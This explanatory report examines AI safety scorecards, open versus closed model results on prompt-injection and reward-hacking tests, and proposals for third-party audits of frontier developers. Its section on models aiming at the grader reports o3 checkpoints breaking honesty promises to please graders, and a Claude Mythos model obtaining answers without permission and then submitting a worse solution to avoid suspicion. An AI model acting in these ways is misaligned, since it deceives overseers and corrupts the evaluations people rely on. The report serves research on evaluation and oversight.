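If a closed model and an open model each fail 20% of the time on their own, safeguards that stop 90% of those failures would cut either model's rate to 2%. A scorecard that tests the closed model with its safeguards and the open one without them would report 2% and 20%, and readers would conclude that the open model is ten times more dangerous. A company that used the same safeguards with both would see no difference.

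However, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's low figure for the browser applies to its own products, which have safeguards that developers who build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface don't get, according to VentureBeat. Tests run through such an interface may therefore compare closed and open models on more equal terms than one would think.

Whether a model is open also predicts the results fairly poorly. In Gray Swan's competition, the four open-weight models did worse than those from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of all. When the researchers reran the winning attacks, 53% worked on the open Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. The pattern is similar for reward hacking. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic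 models bypass evaluation systems less often* reported that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more. Filters for harmful content would seldom stop an agent from cheating on a task, so test conditions are less likely to have distorted this comparison of open and closed models.

Testing open models without filters is the right choice for assessing what a criminal could do with them, but it may still understate the risk, because a criminal who has downloaded a model can do more than switch off its filters. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), a summary of the International AI Safety Report, notes that people can adapt open models to get round their built-in controls. It adds that limited further training can often undo attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. A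 test that only sends requests to the original model doesn't measure the effects of these changes.

A company that deploys an open model for its own customers controls the machine, so it can add its own safeguards. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study of open-weight models, recommends several layers of protection. The company needs a score for the model with those layers on. Publishers could help by testing each open model twice, once on its own and once with a widely available guardrail, using the same guardrail for every model.

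The evidence suggests that open models, as downloaded, tend to resist prompt injection less well than the best closed ones, but it doesn't show that products built on open models are less safe than those built on closed models.

### Safety scores and general ability

A safety benchmark may also measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by combining models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capabilities score, then checking how closely their safety benchmark scores followed it. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a bigger model, then advertise the increase as progress on safety.

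The results varied by subject:

| Link with general ability | Subjects of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Strong: more capable models scored better | Truthfulness, alignment, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Weak | Bias, calibration, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model |
| Reversed: more capable models scored worse | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), knowledge useful for weapons |

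These correlations are historical, since every model in the study is now obsolete, but the choice of tests still affects composite scores. A composite with many tests from the top row will tend to rank the most capable models as the safest, and one with many from the bottom row will tend to do the opposite.

The difference between fixed and adapting attacks counts in favour of security companies that keep finding new attacks. A more recent result also supports them. Dziemian and colleagues compared their attack success rates with the models' scores on a hard science test and found only a weak correlation (−0.31), which could easily be chance. With 13 models, though, the data would fit anything from a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to be safer to a slight tendency for them to be less safe. The better evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the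 science test, yet attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. *Proprietary Problems*, by Cisco's Conley and Chang (2026), also questions the usual practice of reporting one success rate for single messages, partly because earlier analyses had linked such rates to capability.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores are strongly linked to ability. If more capable models really give fewer dangerous answers, buyers benefit whatever the cause. The link is a problem when a developer claims credit for the improvement, or when a regulator assumes that safety will keep improving on its own. A more capable model can also do more damage when it fails, and a failure rate doesn't measure that damage.

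### Models that aim at the grader

Relying on a safety test means assuming that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption may fail if the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem. A model trained by reward may learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, instead of what its developer intended. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from a model's behavior alone whether it learned to do this or to do what the developer intended.

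Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model was trying to do what its developer wanted or what its grader rewarded. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced the same coding task, which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The copies should follow the leaders' preferences if the model is trying to do what its developer wants, and the grader's if it is trying to satisfy the grader.

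They tried this on saved copies from different stages of OpenAI's o3 training. At an earlier stage, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. At a late stage, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though by different amounts.

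The 87% doesn't show that the documents made the late-stage model dishonest, because the model broke its promise about that often before it read any. The 9% is more striking because it shows that the model could keep its promises and did so mostly when it believed the grader would reward it.

Højmark and colleagues had a good reason not to state the grader's preferences in the task itself. When the task did state them, models recognised it as a test in examples the researchers picked out. GPT-5.5 noticed the conflict between the grader and the user, treated it as a test, and sided with the user. An evaluator would normally count that as good behaviour, but the result depended on the model's guess about what the evaluator wanted.

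Reading a model's reasoning only partly helps to detect when it is acting to please graders. In tests aimed at this behaviour, two saved copies of o3 acted to please graders in 39% to 42% of cases but mentioned them in 30% to 32%. Models may also hide good results. The paper cites an Anthropic system card describing a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

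The saved copies had no safety training, and OpenAI never released them, so the percentages can't be applied to products. Safety training may well reduce the problem, but the researchers warn that it may just teach a model what graders reward in more situations. They cite 2025 work in which such training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

This is probably a bigger problem for tests of honesty and cheating than for jailbreak tests. A real criminal's request looks much like a test item, so a model that refuses everything resembling a test will refuse the criminal too. An agent doing office work may have more clues about whether anyone will check the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker was 0.8%, but we can't tell from that score whether it cheats more often when it doesn't suspect a grader. Repeating the o3 experiment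 would help, but it requires permission to train copies of the model, which outsiders usually have only for open-weight models.

### What a bad score and a good score justify

People who build these tests can reply that a test doesn't have to measure safety as a whole to be useful. If an attacker gets a model to send a user's files to a stranger, we know the model can do that, even if the publisher chose its percentages badly. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They criticize comparisons of rates, but they regard red-teaming as a valuable "existence proof" that can reveal failures nobody had thought to look for. NIST, the US standards institute, also values competitions because they show what dedicated attackers can find in models that already resist known attacks.

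A bad score is therefore fairly strong evidence for a narrow claim. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's score of 94.3% within 15 attacks is a good reason not to let that model read a company's email without further protection, and would be even if the true figure were 70%. Before relying on the score, the buyer should look at a few of the failures to make sure they are real harms and not harmless answers about dating apps, and check that the publisher ran the model as the buyer intends to. The score doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in practice or show that the model would also help someone make a weapon.

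A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the test may have left out attacks that would have worked. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that a good grade indicates lower risk than a reference group of available models on the hazards tested, not that a system is free of risk.

Even if each hostile message has only a 0.2% chance of success, a company whose agents read 10,000 of them a year should expect an average of about 20 successful attacks, whether or not the attempts are independent. Real attackers usually know less than the testers did, so the true number may be much lower, but 0.2% is still too high to let an agent make large payments unsupervised.

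A buyer can reasonably use scores to choose between models that faced the same attacks under the same conditions, if the gap is large and the buyer cares about the hazard tested. Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% makes it a much better choice than Nemotron for reading email from strangers. But the buyer would need some other reason to think it's safe to give the model access to the company's bank account.

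## What a third-party audit of model safety would need

A buyer who wants more than a good score before trusting a model could ask for an audit of its developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed how such audits could work and noted that full ones did not yet exist. Several of these researchers work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more business if audits became common, so the proposal deserves the same scrutiny as a vendor's scorecard.

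The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose models are at most a year behind the best available. It applies mainly to those that keep their model weights private.

### What the auditor examines

The auditor would check whether a company's statements about safety and security are true. They would also judge the company's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice, because a company can make a few modest, true claims and still be careless.

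The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by an AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the list missed only incidents that caused minor harm or involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars.

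Most scorecards rate models, whereas this proposal is for an audit of the whole company. It is meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the risk it poses. There are four common ways to make this mistake:

- The auditor tests the main chatbot but never sees a riskier version that the developer built for one customer.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the auditor's conclusion no longer fits the product.
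- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but does harm when it works as an agent through a long series of steps.
- The public product has good defences, but a thief can copy the model from the developer's own computers and run it without them.

A scorecard that tests only publicly available models is exposed to all four problems. To avoid them, auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and its decisions as well as its models. A developer that can't account for a tenth of its computing power may be training a model the auditor doesn't know about, or may just keep bad records, which is also worth knowing. Auditors would examine decisions because a sensible policy may have little effect in practice. A release checklist might require the safety team's approval, but auditors might learn from interviews that managers gave the team only one afternoon to test the model.

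### How confident the auditor can be

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor verifies more and takes less on trust. The costs in the table are their very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
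| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring tools; collusion between several parties |
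| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels describe how sure the auditor is of its conclusions, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are terrible.

The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is where the evidence comes from. If a developer tells an AAL-1 auditor that its safety team approved a release, the auditor will mostly accept that statement. An AAL-2 auditor would read the approval and interview the people who gave it. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other professions wouldn't call AAL-1 an audit.

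An AAL-2 auditor also reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests. If a developer has misreported 10% of its tests and a rerun always exposes a false report, an auditor who reruns five tests at random has a 41% chance of finding at least one false report. Rerunning 20 raises that chance to 88%.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch companies that lie. At AAL-4, several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning, test hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power or theft. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they say this level of auditing isn't feasible yet.

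AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to fall between levels. METR's access to staff and internal systems goes well beyond AAL-1, but Anthropic withholds details of model architecture, whereas an AAL-3 auditor could examine anything.

### Evidence and secrets

The proposal treats access through the ordinary customer interface as the minimum. Auditors would also test helpful-only versions of models and read incident reports, internal risk assessments and records of decisions. If auditors lacked this access, a developer that ran ten safety tests could show them only the three with the best results. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

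Developers have real secrets to protect, and a copied model could lose them money and endanger the public. Auditors could work on the company's premises and devices, each seeing only part of the evidence. Companies already use such "clean teams" when they examine a business they may buy. The auditor also needs to protect its test items from the developer.

Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, software that lets both sides keep their secrets during a test, but only on small systems that aren't in commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else, but they still need too much computing power for routine use on large models.

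Evidence also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and lapse or go under review when one of them changes materially. This would stop a developer from advertising a certificate for a product it has since altered. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or incident as it occurs, and use software to check for changes daily. Nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review, and a rule that counted every small update would make certificates useless.

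### Who can be an auditor

The proposal borrows most of its rules on conflicts of interest from finance.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Lead auditors own no shares directly in the developer, and other team members disclose theirs | An auditor loses money by reporting bad news |
| No single client provides a large share of the auditor's income | The auditor can't afford to offend its biggest client |
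| Auditors keep audits strictly separate from consulting and other services | The auditor checks its own advice, or is lenient in order to sell something else |
| People wait before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction | An auditor judges former colleagues, or tries to impress a future employer |
| Auditors publish their ties and the terms of their contracts | Readers can't see who paid, and developers shop around for the most lenient terms |

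The limit on income from any one client would be hard to meet. In other fields, the usual threshold is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, for equal fees, would get 11% of its income from each. With six clients, it would get 17% from each. AI auditors would therefore need other work, but selling consulting to the same developers would break another rule. Accounting firms and product-testing laboratories have an advantage because most of their clients are in other industries.

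Strict rules would also exclude many of the people who know most about AI, since they own shares in a developer or recently worked for one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor where a long waiting period would shut out too many experts. This is a sensible compromise, but the lead auditor might be unable to check much of the work if the former employee is the only person on the team who understands the training code. The lead auditor should at least sign the findings, since research on financial auditing suggests that signing improves the results.

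Few organisations have all the skills an audit requires. Someone who is good at testing chatbots may know little about biological weapons or how a company's board makes decisions. The proposal lets a lead auditor hire specialists but makes the lead responsible for the whole report, so that nobody can blame a subcontractor for a gap.

Auditors should also choose their own tests and be able to widen an audit when they find something worrying, because a developer that sets a narrow scope can technically keep its promises while leaving the main danger unexamined. They should write down their methods and criteria before seeing any results, so that they can't change the pass mark afterwards. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors, and its objections should be on the record.

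Somebody also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The nonprofit would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

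### Auditors can cause harm

In 2026, misconfigured outside tests let AI models reach the systems of real companies. Tests of hacking ability carry this risk because the evaluator asks a model to break into computers. If someone accidentally leaves a practice network connected to the internet, the model may attack a stranger's server. The server's owner never agreed to take part and may not know that a test is running.

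Most of the security rules in the proposal protect the developer's secrets. Auditors also need rules that protect everyone else. Before a test, they should list the systems the model may access and have a second person confirm that it can't reach any others. During the test, somebody should watch the model's actions and be able to stop it at once. If the model still reaches a system outside the list, the auditor should quickly tell the affected company.

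Illinois gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit contract could set the same deadline for the auditor.

The contract should also specify who pays for any damage. A small nonprofit couldn't compensate a hospital for a week without its computers, and it might refuse risky work if it feared a ruinous lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues support some legal protection for careful auditors, but warn against creating situations where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable.

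### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an audit is easy to arrange, costs the public nothing, and can be done by someone who understands the developer's systems. But the auditor will want next year's contract, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues say that letting companies choose their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They rule out payment by the audited company for audits at AAL-3.

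A regulator could assign the auditor and still make the developer pay a set fee, so firms would have no reason to be lenient to win work. However, officials would need to know which firms are competent. Random assignment worked for audits of chimneys and drains, but here it could easily send a cybersecurity firm to assess biological risks. A government could also assign lenient auditors to companies it favours and harsh ones to its critics.

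A common fund would break the direct financial tie between auditors and the companies they audit. An AAL-2 audit of each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would cost at least $9 million a year in total, which is little for an industry of this size. But if developers control the fund, they can weaken all auditors by keeping the budget small. A flat fee also rewards auditors for doing as little as possible, so someone would have to recheck part of their work.

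Government institutes could do the audits. They don't need fees from developers, and they can use classified intelligence about who might misuse a model. British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. But governments struggle to hire enough experts at public salaries and to keep up with new models. They may also want their own country's developers to beat foreign competitors, or want to buy the model they are testing. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because this avoids giving one institution too much power over AI.

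The evidence best supports a system in which a regulator assigns auditors from an approved list, a common fund pays them, and a random sample of their work is checked again. A similar system worked in Gujarat, though for AI the repeat checks should cover the choice of tests as well as the results.

### Current laws and pledges

No measure in force or due to take effect matches the whole proposal. A dash in the table means that the measure creates no audit duty, so the question doesn't apply.

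| Measure | Who must have an audit | By whom | Scope and access | What becomes public | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, every year from 2028 | An independent third party that the developer hires | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework, including internal controls | A summary and a redacted report | The state attorney general enforces the law |
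| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organisations that the state designates | No guaranteed access | The criteria for designation | A state agency can suspend or end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but it regulates audits needed for compliance with state law | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | No guaranteed access, but the auditor must report material gaps | Details about the auditor; the report goes to the audited company | The same agency can remove an auditor from the register |
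| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | — | — | Developers describe how they use third parties | — |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it, for their riskiest models, with exceptions | Independent outside evaluators | Adequate access, which may include a model's activations | Summaries where needed to manage risk | The EU's AI Office supervises developers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | An outside auditor or evaluator | No legal right of access | No legal duty to publish | No legal power over auditors |

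Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to requiring a real audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. The auditor must be competent, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

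The auditor checks the developer against a safety framework that the developer wrote, so a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one that made strict promises. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. However, DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "internal controls".

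The developer also decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to DLA Piper, the developer publishes the redacted version and sends that same version to the state. Officials may therefore be unable to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and having an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. The auditor would also confirm that any public summary was fair.

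The penalties in Illinois are modest. A summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The maximum first fine is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so it may not persuade a reluctant company on its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state can accept compliance with federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to its own, so audit requirements could also change if the federal government adopts such rules.

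California has more detailed rules for auditors in SB 813, which *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presented as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

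AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest. The text on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work or discussing employment with the company during an audit. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law, keep the evidence for at least 10 years, and let employees report misconduct.

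An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped this rule. An auditor can therefore sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the company a few days later. To guard against such conflicts of interest, Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit.

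A state that combined Illinois's duty to have an audit with California's rules for auditors would get fairly close to the proposal. It would still need a guaranteed right of access and a way to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. It might also need to cover more risks. According to Brundage and colleagues, New York's law and California's main frontier AI law leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on AI, while the European code partly covers them.

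### Objections to audits

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer that only just meets the Illinois threshold. Cost is a stronger objection for auditors and smaller developers. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the responsible agency estimated that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of this and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Charging small nonprofits less would avoid driving out some of the evaluators with the fewest commercial ties.

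The shortage of qualified auditors is more serious. If every large developer needs an audit before there are enough good auditors, bad ones will do some of the audits. Citizen Portal reported that a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft of AB 1405 premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that a register without such standards would create distrust.

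California's timetable partly addresses her concern. The state must publish its criteria for designated organisations by January 2028, a year before it restricts audits for compliance with state law to registered auditors. But the deadline doesn't guarantee that the criteria will be good. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills, and accrediting people by specialty. Legislators could also require only AAL-1 at first and raise the requirement as more auditors qualify.

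The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit auditors' access. Each additional auditor with access to a model gives spies another person to bribe and thieves another laptop to steal, and an auditor who works for two rivals might accidentally pass an idea from one to the other. On-site work and separate teams reduce these risks but can't remove them. At AAL-1, auditors don't need the model weights, so the risk is small. At higher levels, it could be large enough that a badly protected audit does more harm than good.

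People may also treat a passed audit as proof of safety. Financial auditors have long had this problem, since the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud when auditors promise much less. Suppose 20% of developers have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds 60% of these flaws with no false alarms. About 9% of the developers that pass will still have a serious flaw. That is less than half the original risk, but a buyer who thinks the risk is zero may take inadequate precautions.

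Companies have an incentive to encourage this misunderstanding, particularly if passing an audit protects them in court. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless someone showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. This rule is better because a developer that passed a shallow audit can still lose in court.

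Audits can also become a formality if developers know exactly which tests to prepare for. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping an audit's goals fixed while changing its methods as models change. This makes results harder to compare from year to year, but comparable results have little value if every company has learned how to get them.

### Gray Swan's tracker, line by line

Gray Swan doesn't present its Frontier Hazard Tracker as an audit, so failing these requirements is not a serious fault. Comparing the tracker with the proposal still helps show how much readers must take on trust.

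| Requirement | What Gray Swan does | Does it meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the whole company | Tests how models behave | No |
| State the criteria | Explains what each percentage counts, but a percentage isn't a pass or a fail | Partly |
| Get inside access | Scores models for the tracker on its own initiative | No |
| Keep conclusions current | Adds new models and keeps a public changelog | Mostly |
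| Avoid dependence on one client | Names only some of its customers | Readers can't tell |
| Separate audits from other services | Sells tests and attack data to developers it scores, and protective software to companies that use AI | No |
| Manage personal ties | Its co-founder chairs the safety committee on OpenAI's board | Not to the proposed standard |
| Have the right skills | Has run 19 attack competitions and worked with two government institutes | Yes, for attack testing |
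| Protect the test | Keeps its test items private | Yes |
| Let others check the work | Releases its results data but not its test items | Partly |
| Hear objections | Lets readers report errors | Partly |
| Sign a conclusion | Publishes scores | No |
| Answer to an oversight body | Answers to its customers and readers | No |

Gray Swan could easily meet some of these requirements, for example by naming all its customers. It would have to give up part of its business to remove the conflict of interest created by its other services, and it can get inside access only if developers agree.

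Audits also couldn't replace the tracker. At the estimated price of AAL-1, auditing 78 models would cost between $23 million and $47 million, and many of the audits would be out of date within months. By comparison, Gray Swan raised $40 million in its May 2026 funding round. Buyers comparing dozens of models will still need scorecards, and are more likely to see audits of one or two leading developers than of every model.

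A cheaper step would be to audit the tracker itself. An outside auditor could read the private test items, rerun a random sample, check the graders' decisions, and look for results that Gray Swan left out. The auditor could also see the full customer list in confidence and compare customers' scores with those of other developers. The auditor would then sign a public report on whether Gray Swan had followed its published method and treated developers alike. One audit could cover all 78 models without any developer having to give the auditor inside access.
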